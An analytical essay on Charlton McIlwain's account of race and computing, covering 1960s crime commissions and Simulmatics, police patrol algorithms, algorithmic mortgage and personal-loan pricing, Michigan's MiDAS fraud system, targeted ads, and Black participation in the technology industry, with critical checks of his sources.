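# Charlton McIlwain on racial justice and who controls AI

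## McIlwain's work and his history of race and computing

Charlton McIlwain is a professor of media, culture and communication at New York University who studies race, digital media and activism for racial justice. He argues that computing harms Black Americans largely because of choices people make before anyone writes code: which problem a system should solve, who gets to build it and who profits. *Black Software* (2019), his best-known book, traces Black Americans' involvement with computing from the 1960s to Black Lives Matter, and much of his later writing on algorithms builds on that history.

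McIlwain's early research examined how candidates appeal to race to gain an edge in elections, the subject of *Race Appeal* (2011), which he wrote with Stephen Caliendo. In Vallejo and McIlwain's *Black Participation in the Development of Digital Spaces* (2023), an interview for the Social Science Research Council, he recalls turning to technology around 2010, when he began asking whether the internet was racist in its structure. He assumed that others had already done this work, but they had not. *Black Software* began as a search for the online roots of Black Lives Matter, and he planned to start the story in about 1994, when the internet reached the general public. Then he interviewed William Murrell, and Murrell said he had first gone online in about 1978. McIlwain moved his starting point back to the early 1960s, when modern computing and the civil rights movement were both maturing.

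Around 2015 or 2016, McIlwain founded the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, a network of scholars who study technology and race together. The center's profile page, *Charlton McIlwain*, also lists him as vice provost for faculty engagement and development at NYU and president of the board of the research institute Data & Society.

### Terms

McIlwain uses "Black software" to mean what people make computers do, who designs the program, for what purpose, and who becomes its data. Purpose comes first, and the early decision about what a technology should solve is called problem definition. His question about who controls technology requires distinguishing participation, ownership and control. Participation is having a part in computing as a user, worker, designer or adviser, which a person can do without ownership or control. Ownership is holding the companies, capital or systems,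 and so receiving the profit. Control is the power to decide what gets built, how people use it and whether it stops.

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated decision system leads to worse treatment or worse outcomes for a group. A related concept in American law, disparate impact, covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent. Advocates of algorithmic justice see such harms as matters of civil rights and power as well as technical error. They are therefore wary of technical fixes, which aim to remove bias by changing the data, code or model but don't change the institution using the system.

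AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that act against their developers' intentions. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals and values its developers or society intend. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The historical argument

McIlwain's history comes down to three claims:

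1. Officials in the 1960s treated Black protest and Black crime, rather than racism, as the problem facing the country.
2. They enlisted computers, fresh from successes in war and space exploration, to solve it.
3. The data systems that came out of this effort shaped later policing, including racial profiling and predictive policing (the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it).

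Black Americans had little say in any of this. McIlwain writes in *Black Software* that the elite institutions developing the first digital computers "locked black Americans out of their ranks", a passage reproduced in Whiki's reading notes, *McIlwain 2020*. He does not think the outcome was inevitable. "From where I sit, we chose the wrong path," he told a technology conference, according to MIT Sloan.

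Two presidential commissions in this history are easy to confuse. Lyndon Johnson set up a crime commission in 1965 to look at police, courts and prisons, and its staff included engineers and mathematicians. In 1967 he set up the Kerner Commission to explain that summer's riots, and it hired a company called Simulmatics.

### Simulmatics and the 1960 election

McIlwain's (2020) MIT Technology Review article, *Of course technology perpetuates racism. It was designed that way*, opens with the story of Simulmatics. In 1960, he writes, Democratic leaders worried about John F. Kennedy's weak support among Black voters. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, offered to feed data from past elections into a computer, model how people voted, predict which policy positions would win votes and advise the campaign. He started Simulmatics to do this. "He succeeded, Kennedy was elected," McIlwain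 concludes.

The historian Jill Lepore, whose book *If Then* is about the company, gives a different account. In Data & Society's *We Don’t Want the Program* (2020), a public conversation about the book, she says that Ed Greenfield, an advertising man who supported civil rights, founded the firm in 1959. Its program sorted American voters into 480 types and used them to simulate the election. Black voters had moved towards the Republicans under Eisenhower, and Greenfield hoped a simulation that counted them would persuade the Democratic candidate to take a stronger line on civil rights.

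McIlwain takes the company's marketing at face value when he says "he succeeded." The campaign certainly used the simulator, as Lepore writes in a New Yorker article extracted by History News Network, but whether it won Kennedy the election is less certain. The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, a review of her book, treats that claim as the company's own boast. According to Business Standard's *Before Google and Facebook*, a famous Harper's story about the computer behind Kennedy was a publicity stunt, and its author had edited the reports he was describing.

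The episode also doesn't fit well with his first claim, because the client in 1960 wanted to win Black votes and was advised to support civil rights. It does support a weaker point, which Lepore makes herself: in the year of the Greensboro lunch-counter sit-ins, when anyone could learn what Black Americans wanted by turning on the television, a group of social scientists chose to write a FORTRAN program to find out. Black voters were treated as data for a model whose purpose other people decided.

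### The 1967 fieldwork

The Kerner Commission's contract matters more to the argument because the government was the client for work on Black protest. McIlwain calls the work large-scale surveillance under the guise of a media study. He writes that teams of three went into the riot areas and interviewed "strategically important black people", then other residents, in places such as barbershops and churches. They asked about news coverage, but also collected data on how people moved around the city during the unrest, whom they talked to and how they prepared for the aftermath, along with toll-booth usage, petrol sales and bus routes. McIlwain says the aim was to trace how information flowed during protests, identify the influential people and "decapitate the protests' leadership".

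Some of this matches the company's own final report, *News Media Coverage of the 1967 Urban Riots*, in which the project director, Chaneles (1968), describes two studies. In the larger one, researchers analyzed news content in 15 cities, from three days before each riot to three days after. They coded 955 television sequences and 3,779 newspaper articles, put the codes on punch cards and cross-tabulated them by computer.

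McIlwain is referring to the smaller study. Teams of two Black interviewers and one white interviewer spoke to 567 Black and 191 white people in Detroit, Milwaukee, Cincinnati, Tampa, Newark, Atlanta and New Haven. They met people in pool halls, taxis, barbershops, churches and private homes. The interviewees included unemployed adults, teenagers who had left school, merchants, church leaders and members of political and community action groups. Conversations were informal, with no fixed order of questions. The topics Chaneles lists all concern the media: whether coverage was fair, which outlets were best and worst, whether reporting had helped riots spread, and whether it matched what people had seen.

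The teams, the venues and the presence of local leaders among the interviewees are therefore on record. So is some interest in how news spread, since Chaneles reports that 79 per cent of the Black interviewees had heard of the riots by word of mouth. But McIlwain's essay quotes no document for the toll booths, the petrol sales or the plan to remove protest leaders, and nothing in Chaneles's list of topics points towards them. This doesn't refute him, because a government that wanted intelligence on protesters would be unlikely to say so in a report to a public commission. Chaneles also notes that the company had preserved all its data for "qualified researchers", so the material could have reached others, though this evidence doesn't show that it did.

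Ironically, the company's findings were close to McIlwain's own complaint about the government. Chaneles concluded that television tended to show the riots as events that called for law enforcement and neglected the grievances behind them. The commission later criticised the press for its poor coverage of Black life, and Johnson rejected the commission's recommendations, according to History Matters. If the fieldwork did reach the police, it probably did not do so through the published report.

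McIlwain raised the question of motive with Lepore at the Data & Society event, where the host read out his question about the company's role in "fomenting" the anti-Black politics of the 1960s. Lepore replied that the staff would have been shocked at the idea. She said they were among the most progressive social scientists in the country, and that they tried to predict riots in order to prevent violence and to amplify people who were protesting against police brutality. She called the result "super creepy" but "largely unintended".

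If McIlwain means by "designed that way" that the designers set out to harm Black people, Lepore's evidence counts heavily against him. But the body of his essay supports another reading, compatible with good intentions, in which harm follows when a society defines people of colour as the problem and then asks well-meaning technicians to solve it.

Lepore's account of the company's influence is a bigger difficulty for McIlwain. Simulmatics never had enough data to do most of its projects well, and computers were too slow and too expensive for its business to be profitable. In 1965 it turned to work for the Defense Department in Vietnam, which was controversial enough to hasten its decline, and by August 1970 it was bankrupt. Lepore does see a legacy, writing in a passage that Digital Trends quotes that the company's mission had become that of many corporations by the early twenty-first century,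 including "predictive policing consultants". But a later firm can have the same mission without having inherited anything from Simulmatics. McIlwain concedes that the company's work did not directly achieve its purpose, since nobody went to jail or disappeared because of it. He then says that "this kind of information" helped to create the criminal justice information systems that followed, but he needs some connection other than Simulmatics to support that claim.

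### Johnson's crime commission

*The 1960s Experiment That Created Today’s Biased Police Surveillance*, published by Bunk, is an extract from McIlwain's chapter in *You Are Not Expected to Understand This*, a 2022 collection edited by Torie Bosch. It begins with the 1965 uprising in the Watts district of Los Angeles. McIlwain argues that white Americans took Watts as proof that Black people were lawless, and that the crime problem President Johnson's crime commission was studying became identified with Black people. In the spring of 1966 Johnson added a Science and Technology Task Force to the commission and, McIlwain writes, appointed Saul Gass to lead it. Gass was an IBM mathematician who had managed the company's computing work for Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space.

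McIlwain gets some details wrong. The task force's official report, the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Task Force Report* (1967), names Alfred Blumstein as director and lists Gass as the staff member for police operations. McIlwain also quotes a long passage as the president's justification, including a line about 200,000 scientists and engineers working on military problems while only a handful work on crime. Almost the same sentence opens the report, so the words seem to be the commission's, not Johnson's. Blumstein (2018), in *Science and technology and the president's crime commission past and future*, recalls that the commission added the task force as "somewhat of an afterthought" because science and criminal justice had had so little to do with each other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Johnson had placed his hopes in one man from IBM.

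The claim that officials applied military computing to crime is the best-documented link in McIlwain's history, and none of this weakens it. The Institute for Defense Analyses did the work under a Justice Department grant routed through the Defense Department, and its staff presented military research as the model for what science could do for the police.

The task force is also a very good illustration of problem definition. Its members wrote that they had to "begin not with the technology but with the problem", and they laid out their reasoning as a staircase:

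- The goal is to reduce crime.
- One way to reduce crime is to deter people from committing it.
- The police deter people mainly by threatening to catch them.
- Police catch more offenders when they respond quickly.
- The best way to respond quickly, for the money, is to automate the communications centre with computers and car locators.

Each step is reasonable given the one before, but anyone who follows them will end up buying equipment for the police. The authors knew how much they had left out. They did not try to address the basic causes of crime and hardly looked beyond the criminal justice system for ways to control it. They played down the social and behavioural sciences, partly because other branches of the commission were covering them. They chose police operations because they thought technology could bring the quickest improvement there. This gives McIlwain a very clear example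 of people choosing a question because their tools were good at answering it.

The task force concentrated on crimes such as murder, robbery, burglary and car theft, and paid "only limited attention" to public disorder such as the riots. But McIlwain reports that Gass, one of its members, often mentioned the need for "contingency riot and other emergency plans". The task force also noted that a radio transmitter in every car would cut car theft drastically but could create "an intolerable climate of surveillance", and said the public should decide whether the gain was worth it.

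The crime commission recommended criminal justice information systems in February 1967, based on work from the summer and autumn of 1966. Simulmatics sent out its interviewers after the riots of summer 1967, so the company's data cannot have prompted that recommendation. The 2020 essay draws a line from Simulmatics to police databases, but the documented line starts with the commission, and Simulmatics was at most a parallel example of the same way of thinking.

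### Computers in the police department

Gass contributed the Police Beat Algorithm, a method for dividing a city into patrol areas and deciding how many officers and vehicles each should get. Kalat explains in *Nervous System*, a column for a consulting firm, that the method weighted each type of crime by its seriousness. It then combined past crime records with census data on five variables: the number of serious crimes, population, land area, crime relative to population, and crime relative to area.

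Race is not one of the five. The worry is a feedback loop, because police record the crime they notice, and they notice more where they patrol more. If a department sends its officers wherever the records show most crime, they will record more crime there, and next year's figures will seem to justify the decision. The heading of the Bunk extract therefore calls the algorithm's outputs self-fulfilling prophecies. The mechanism is plausible, though its strength should vary with the offence. Victims usually report a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas an officer has to be present to find drugs in someone's pocket. Gass's method relied on offences that victims tend to report, which should weaken the loop but not remove it.

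Police in Kansas City, Missouri, put these ideas into practice. In April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, they fired tear gas at students marching in protest. Riots followed, and police killed five Black men and a teenager, all unarmed. On 1 July the city switched on a system called ALERT, which linked patrol officers to a central command and to the FBI's computer in Washington. Kalat presents it as the police chief's response to the unrest. Twelve weeks is very little time to procure a computer network, so some of the planning presumably began before the unrest.

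The city then tested its methods, and the results were poor. In one experiment, from 1972 to 1973, some officers concentrated on high-crime locations identified from the computerised data and others on particular suspects. Neither group did substantially better than officers working as usual. In another, the department used the algorithm to lay out fifteen beats. It left patrols unchanged in five, nearly eliminated them in five and doubled or tripled them in the rest. Neither serious crime nor residents' sense of safety differed between the groups.

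Shortly afterwards the department used the algorithm with ALERT's data to predict where Christmas robberies would happen, then saturated mainly Black neighbourhoods with patrols, undercover officers and informants. Robberies fell 27 per cent from the year before. There was no comparison area to establish whether the patrols caused the drop, and the controlled experiments had just given reason to doubt that they did. Kalat thinks the apparent success still helped to embed racial profiling in police practice.

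If his account is right, a tool from Johnson's task force, running on a police database, directed extra policing at Black residents in one city, which links the commission to policing in practice. McIlwain's third claim, that such systems were "laying the foundation" for profiling, predictive policing and the incarceration of millions, is far broader, and evidence from one city isn't enough to support it. A full case would have to separate the effect of the computers from that of sentencing laws, drug policy and police budgets, all of which could have filled prisons even if police had kept their records on paper.

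### Race-neutral technology and the fix in code

McIlwain told Vallejo in the 2023 interview that for most of the computer age, people have thought technology had nothing to do with race. In the 1960s they didn't connect the two, and in the early 1990s they went further and hoped the internet would free everyone from skin colour altogether. Someone who starts from that view will see a racist outcome as a malfunction in an otherwise neutral tool, to be fixed by making the code less biased.

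McIlwain also says that officials in the 1960s were "stark and explicit" about using computers on what they called the Negro problem. This can fit with his claim that thinking about computing left race out, because the engineers and enthusiasts who did that thinking may not have been the people who decided what to use computers for. On this view, the picture of computing as neutral survived because the people best placed to correct it thought only about the machines.

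The police staircase shows why McIlwain expects so little from better code. Even if a programmer removed every statistical bias from a patrol model, it would still only allocate patrols. It couldn't recommend a youth centre or a change in the law, because nobody gave it those options. In a book extract published by Engadget, Meredith Broussard draws on McIlwain's history to describe how police departments organised themselves around numbers they believed to be "objective" and "neutral", which made the later move to AI models easy.

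Lepore disagrees with McIlwain over motives but reaches a similar position here. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent in a question about how industry could build systems that support democracy. Lepore answered that the question rested on a "debugging mentality". She said the deeper criticism came from people who did not want a program that worked better or faster: "We don't want the program."

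Still, a technology's origins do not determine what would improve it now. A police force may have bought a database for bad reasons in 1968 and have good uses for it today, and a biased model may do less harm once repaired. McIlwain's history gives a reason to ask what a system is for before asking how accurate it is. Whether repairing code reduces discrimination is an empirical question, and the evidence from lending is far more relevant to it than the events in Kansas City.

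## Lending, automated decisions and the limits of technical fixes

On 6 December 2019 McIlwain testified before a House of Representatives task force on artificial intelligence. He had been an expert witness in two federal lawsuits over predatory mortgages aimed at Black and Latino home buyers. In his testimony, he used a home loan to explain how automated decisions work. McIlwain (2019) described a bank with two algorithms. One predicts whether an applicant will default, perhaps giving most weight to the credit score, then income, then existing debt, and rejects anyone who looks too risky. The other sets the interest rate for everyone who passes. It charges riskier borrowers more and is also meant to maximise the bank's profit.

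A bank seeking profit may charge equally risky borrowers different rates, because it can charge more where customers are unlikely to find a better offer. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants have the same mix of credit scores, incomes and debts, and the bank approves 80 from each group. A rate of 6 per cent would cover its costs and the risk. The pricing algorithm adds 0.2 percentage points in areas with many competing lenders and 0.4 in areas with few, and more Black than white borrowers live in areas with few.

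| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 80 | 80 |
| Pay 6.4% (few lenders nearby) | 60 | 20 |
| Pay 6.2% (many lenders nearby) | 20 | 60 |
| Average rate | 6.35% | 6.25% |

Approval is even-handed, but Black borrowers pay an average of 0.10 percentage points more in interest, or about $300 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. Neither algorithm uses race, and both work as the bank intends.

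### The mortgage study

McIlwain's evidence that this happens in practice was a 2019 working paper by the law professor Robert Bartlett and three colleagues at Berkeley. To separate discrimination from ordinary differences in risk, they relied on how many American mortgages are guaranteed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee these mortgages against default and charge lenders a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Once a lender has paid the fee, it carries little of the default risk. So if two borrowers in the same fee bracket pay different interest rates, creditworthiness is unlikely to be the reason.

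In the working paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing, which cost them $765 million a year in total. McIlwain told the task force that algorithmic lenders discriminated 40 per cent less than face-to-face lenders and, on balance, did not discriminate in approvals, but still charged Black and Latino borrowers more.

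The first of those findings has not held up well. *Berkeley Haas's Morse* (Gold, 2019) described an earlier draft in May 2019, in which the gap was 5.3 basis points at online lenders and 5.6 overall, so borrowing online made almost no difference. The final version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), put the yearly cost at over $450 million and left the 40 per cent figure out of its summary of the results. It reported that online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on Federal Housing Administration-insured loans from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing loans with the same insurance from 2018 and 2019.

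McIlwain could not have known this in 2019. The published paper still supports his larger point that automated lenders still charge minority borrowers more for the same risk, but the favorable evidence he conceded to the other side is now weaker. The comparison was also never a clean test of algorithms against people, since traditional lenders use automated underwriting too.

Bartlett explained to Fortune (2019) why online lenders are even-handed in approving loans: "Algorithms are programmed not to leave money on the table." Turning away a qualified borrower loses money, so a lender seeking profit has a reason to approve applicants equally, but not to offer them equal prices. Reporters at The Markup, however, found racial gaps in mortgage approval nationally and in 89 metropolitan areas. In Chicago, lenders were 2.5 times as likely to reject Black applicants as white ones. The public mortgage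 records behind such comparisons leave out credit scores, so some of that gap could reflect differences in risk.

### A lender that undercharged Black borrowers

Bartlett also worked on a more recent audit that complicates McIlwain's case, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). It examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019, with no human involvement in approval or pricing. The researchers had every variable the lender's model used, which outsiders almost never get. The platform had estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and home areas, and gender was estimated from first names.

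The test compares profits. If a lender judges risk correctly and prices accordingly, loans to every group should earn about the same return, and an unusually high return suggests that the lender is overcharging that group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent, against 8.3 per cent for men. So Black borrowers got relatively good prices for their actual risk, and women got bad ones. The lender was not knowingly accepting lower returns from safer customers, because its own profit targets for Black borrowers were among the highest.

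To find the cause, Coots and colleagues rebuilt the risk model from the same variables, without race or gender. The rebuilt model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender removed both errors but hardly improved the ranking of borrowers by risk (the score rose from 0.665 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Under the corrected model, approvals of Black applicants would fall by three percentage points and their average annual rate would rise by 0.8 points. A lender couldn't legally use this model, because fair-lending law forbids basing decisions on race or gender.

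This result is compatible with the mortgage study. The loans are of a different kind, and the lender's mistakes here were about default, a risk that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac largely bear for mortgage lenders. The result also comes from one platform, and the test covers only the prices of loans people received, so it would miss discrimination against applicants the lender rejected.

The audit supports McIlwain's advice to the task force not to take a race-blind approach to algorithmic bias, because the errors in this race-blind model could be found only by looking at race. It is also awkward for him, because correcting those errors would make Black borrowers worse off. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility among many, that groups with similar incomes differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money runs short. If that is right, an accurate model would penalize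 Black borrowers for having less to fall back on. That would be stronger evidence than the study he cited for McIlwain's view that fair code can't cure an unfair society, because it would hold even for a model that made no mistakes.

### Michigan's fraud system

McIlwain's other main example was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's unemployment agency used from 2013 to detect fraud. He told Congress that it had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, that it was wrong 85 per cent of the time and that no human checked its findings before penalties began.

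McIlwain's source was Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article in an engineering magazine. A review of the period from October 2013 to September 2015 found that the computer alone had decided 40,195 fraud cases, about 34,000 of them (85 per cent) wrongly. Staff were involved in another 22,589 cases, of which 44 per cent were wrong. In total, the agency made roughly 44,000 false findings, so McIlwain's figure is, if anything, too low. The error rate across all cases was about 70 per cent.

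Some sources give a figure of 93 per cent, which comes from an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) repeats it alongside an estimate of 40,000 people wrongly accused. The 85 per cent figure is better for the automated cases because the later review separated them from cases that staff had handled.

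Michigan Engineering (2019) describes a man whose supposed overpayment of $4,300 became a demand for about $22,000 after a 400 per cent penalty and interest. The system then seized more than $10,000 from him, again without human involvement. Others went bankrupt or lost their homes. In a class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants argued that the agency had violated their right to due process. The Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages under the state constitution, and three months later the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. An earlier ruling had excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015, and by Carr's count only about 3,000 people were left to share the settlement when a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state acknowledged it had failed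 to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

MiDAS is strong evidence that an automated system can do enormous damage when nobody checks it. The lawsuit was about due process, and none of these figures compares Black claimants with white ones, so the case is not evidence of racial discrimination. It does fit McIlwain's argument about problem definition, which he developed from the policing systems of the 1960s. Michigan's agency wanted to catch fraud, cut costs and shed more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff, and by its own measures MiDAS looked like a success. Charette reports that the agency's income from fraud cases rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, and that the agency defended the system while appeals were overturning its fraud findings.

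### Advertising for college scholarships

Chang, Bui and McIlwain (2021), in *Targeted Ads and/as Racial Discrimination*, used data from the digital marketing service SEMrush to see which websites compete for the search term "college scholarships" in 202 zip codes in and around New York. For each site, they took the 20 zip codes where it was most visible and used census data to add up the white, Black and Asian residents. A search for "covid-19" produced the same sites at the same levels of visibility everywhere, but a search for "college scholarships" did not. The table gives their results for three institutions. Its second row shows the city's population, counting only white, Black and Asian residents so that it can be compared with the other figures.

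| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, share of all residents | 45% | 19% | 12% |
| New York, share of the three groups | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Landmark | 71% | 6% | 21% |
| City University of New York (CUNY) | 37% | 42% | 19% |
| Hope | 50% | 14% | 33% |

Chang and colleagues compare the institutions with the first row and conclude that CUNY reaches Black audiences at more than twice the expected rate. But each institution's figures add up to about 98 per cent and the city's to only 76, so the second row seems the fairer comparison. Using it lowers CUNY's ratio to about 1.7 and puts Hope's white share below the city's, though they describe it as slightly above. Landmark's low share in Black neighbourhoods also becomes more striking, at 6 per cent against the city's 25.

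It is less clear that the data show advertisers choosing their audiences. SEMrush ranked the sites by their position in Google's search results, and one of the sites most associated with Black areas of New York is the public library in Phoenix, Arizona, which has no obvious reason to advertise there. Chang and colleagues accept that the pattern could be unintentional and that income, which they did not control for, might explain some of it. Unequal exposure is also not always harmful. CUNY is a public university, and a Black student in the Bronx may be glad to hear from it. The researchers worry about "predatory inclusion", in which companies seek out disadvantaged people to sell them something bad, such as an expensive online degree paid for with debt. Testing for that would require the text of the advertisements and the terms of the offers, which the researchers planned to study later.

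The study is best read as showing that researchers can audit a closed system from outside, using zip codes in place of the data companies won't release. In November 2022, the same three researchers published a follow-up, *The Infrastructure of Algorithmic Discrimination*, through the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies.

### How far technical fixes can go

McIlwain supports some technical fixes. He told the task force that biased outcomes usually come from bad data, from wrong inferences when developers combine datasets, or from models whose workings nobody can trace. He wants algorithms that outsiders can inspect, audits before a system goes into wide use, a person who checks its outputs, and a study of how it will affect each racial group. Civil rights groups now make similar demands. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Recommendations to ensure AI systems help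 close the racial wealth gap* (2026) calls on lawmakers to require risk assessments for housing technologies and to make landlords disclose in advance, in plain language, when they use automated tools to screen tenants or set rents.

But he thinks such measures don't address the main problem. He called algorithmic discrimination a civil rights issue and quoted the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, who had written about automation decades earlier: "The chief problem is not automation, but social injustice itself." According to the official hearing record, the House Financial Services Committee's *Robots on Wall Street* (2020), he closed his spoken statement by citing the mortgage study and concluding that discrimination persists "even with the aid of a fair, accurate, and transparent algorithmic system".

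The mortgage study can't support that conclusion, because the lenders in it used an unfair system that charged some people more than others for the same risk. Bartlett and his colleagues showed that automating a decision doesn't make it fair, not that a lender who tried to make it fair would fail. In his written testimony, McIlwain says the remaining gap "can only be ascribed to" systemic and structural discrimination, but the passage he quotes from the study points to a more specific cause, the lenders' pricing strategies, which his own list of the causes of bias leaves out. A pricing algorithm with perfect data and transparent code can still overcharge Black borrowers if its purpose is to charge whatever people will pay.

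A defender of technical fixes can build on this. The agency could stop MiDAS from ruining people without first ending poverty or racism in Michigan. It had to stop letting the computer find people guilty of fraud without human review, which it did in September 2015. The error rate was about half as high where staff were involved, though those cases may have been easier, and 44 per cent is still terrible. Audits are also getting easier, because the profit test that Coots and colleagues used needs only repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's race. A family that gets a fair mortgage rate next year is better off even if the wider injustice remains.

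This is a good reply to people who would put off repairs until society changes. McIlwain isn't one of them, since he told Congress to do everything possible to make algorithms fairer. McIlwain (2020) returned to the subject in MIT Technology Review with *AI Has Exacerbated Racial Bias in Housing*. The article is about whether machines can ever be fairer than humans, and the rest of its title is the question of whether AI could help eliminate the bias instead.

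Getting an institution to adopt a fix that costs it money is harder than designing the fix. The bank in the example could close its racial gap by adding 0.2 points to everyone's rate. A programmer could make the change in minutes, but the bank would give up income from 80 of its 160 borrowers and is unlikely to do so unless a competitor or the law forces it to.

The law is fairly demanding on paper. Coots and colleagues explain that courts have read the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to prohibit both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. A plaintiff must identify a specific practice that produces a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the only purpose courts have accepted in lending is judging creditworthiness. In 2008 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to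 let the lender Countrywide defend its prices as the result of "market forces". The bank in the example would have little other defense, although no court had yet applied these rules to algorithmic pricing when Coots and colleagues wrote.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to disparate-impact cases. That September Turner Lee (2025), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the government had revoked its 2023 guidance on bias in AI lending and housing decisions, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had shrunk and stopped much of its work. In November the bureau proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not cover disparate impact.

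In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student-loan company over AI underwriting that, Turner Lee says, disproportionately penalised non-white and non-citizen applicants. Oregon, New Jersey and California have issued guidance that their consumer-protection laws can apply to AI systems. Borrowers' protection from biased models therefore increasingly depends on which state they live in.

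## Black participation, ownership and control

Fair-lending law restrains the people who run a pricing system but doesn't change who runs it, which McIlwain also wants to do. He says so most directly in his 2020 Slate essay, *The Three Civil Rights–Era Leaders Who Warned of Computers and Racism*. If the country had listened to those leaders, he writes, more Black, Latino and Asian people would now be leaders and owners in the computing industry.

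McIlwain is most precise about participation. He wants technologists of colour at every level of the industry and of the bodies that govern it, in proportion to their share of the population. He asks for measurable progress over 10, 20 or 50 years, with long-term public and private funding.

When McIlwain discusses ownership, he mostly describes the problem. According to Sara Brown's *3 ways to make technology more equitable*, he said at the EmTech MIT conference that chances to use, develop and profit from technology go mostly to white and wealthy people, or to people with connections to capital. In a radio interview, Wood's *How the history of Blackness on the internet was erased* (2021), he said Black culture powers the internet but nobody has pushed for specific ways for Black cultural producers to profit from it. He didn't propose any in that interview.

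Control is the vaguest of the three. In *Black Software*, McIlwain writes that MIT was excluding Black people from "designing, building, or deciding what computing systems would be built" when it decided in 1964 that it could handle only a single-digit number of Black students. This implies that Black people should have a say in such decisions, but it does not specify through which body, or what power they would have to refuse a system.

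### Four civil rights leaders on automation

McIlwain takes much of his thinking here from the 1960s. A. Philip Randolph, who led the union of railway sleeping-car porters, thought it foolish to resist machines and wanted to cut working hours instead. He expected a 40-hour week to create a thousand jobs in his own field. If a railway needed 48,000 hours of porters' work a week, for example, it could employ 1,000 porters for 48 hours each, but it would need 1,200 at 40 hours each. This holds only if the amount of work stays the same. If porters keep their old weekly pay, each hour costs the railway more, and it may cut the service or automate faster.

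When McIlwain quoted Randolph to Congress in 2019, he presented the passage as an argument for preparing workers for the jobs automation would create. But in the passage, the new jobs come from shorter hours, and Randolph doesn't mention training. Shorter hours at the same pay give every worker part of what the machine saves, whereas training helps one worker compete for a job. Randolph also called technology the "collective creation of the people" and said they should therefore share in its fruits. He held the community and the government responsible for making it serve the public. These positions go further than anything McIlwain asked of Congress.

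Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black congressman, expected racism to determine whom automation hurt. He said that employers hired the Black worker last and fired him first, and that the new era of automation "does not include him".

Bayard Rustin, who organised the 1963 March on Washington, wanted planning that looked decades ahead. In 1965, when companies and officials were offering short job-training courses in poor Black neighbourhoods, he objected that the courses raised hopes the country had no plan to meet. McIlwain says Rustin was thinking about where Black people would stand in 1995 and 2015. Rustin distinguished automation, in which computers carry out industrial processes, from "cybernation", in which they also learn. This distinction probably explains his impatience with short courses, since workers could lose the jobs they had trained for as machines improved.

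A retail company had developed a database of shoplifters for a New York department store, and Roy Wilkins, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), feared that such systems would absorb the stereotype of Black people as criminals. But he was also hopeful about computers, and in a 1967 newspaper column, "Computerize the Race Problem?", he asked whether one could process the facts about race and outline what Americans owed one another.

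McIlwain regrets that nobody took up that question. Yet seven months after the Slate essay he published *Racism Cannot Be Reduced to Mere Computation* (2020), an essay about a short story in which a city's data scientists devise an algorithm for paying reparations. He argued that no data could measure what the country lost when a mob lynched someone, and that an algorithm couldn't make white Americans share their wealth. The two essays are compatible if Wilkins wanted the computer only to describe the obligations and expected people to meet them. But the Kerner Commission had already described them in 1968, when it blamed white racism for the conditions behind the riots. By McIlwain's own account the nation dismissed its report, so a better question was not enough to make the people in power act on an answer they disliked.

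### The workforce figures

In his testimony, McIlwain gave these shares for the technology industry:

| | African American | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 4% | 7% |
| Managers | 2% | 5% |
| Executives | 1% | 3% |

His source was a dataset on Silicon Valley, so the figures may not describe technology workers elsewhere. He said that Black, Hispanic and Asian people together made up 22 per cent of the finance workforce. Black people held 4.4 per cent of jobs in the securities business, he said, and their share of both entry-level and senior jobs across the financial sector had fallen between 2007 and 2015. All these figures are at least seven years old.

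McIlwain concluded that automation in finance would put underrepresented groups most at risk. He cited a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over at least half of the sector's key tasks, especially collecting and processing data. But having few jobs in an industry does not necessarily put a group at higher risk of losing them. The risk depends on which jobs its members do and whom employers dismiss first, and the testimony does not break down data-processing jobs by race. Powell's "last-hired, first-fired" would explain a higher risk if it still held in 2019, which McIlwain assumed from earlier downturns.

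He asked for research on how automation would affect workers, specific goals for retraining them, and a commitment to bring more people of colour into finance and technology and make full use of them there. These requests are sensible, but they concern only participation. A Black engineer at a bank might be the first to notice that its pricing algorithm overcharges Black borrowers, but would still need someone senior to agree to give up the income.

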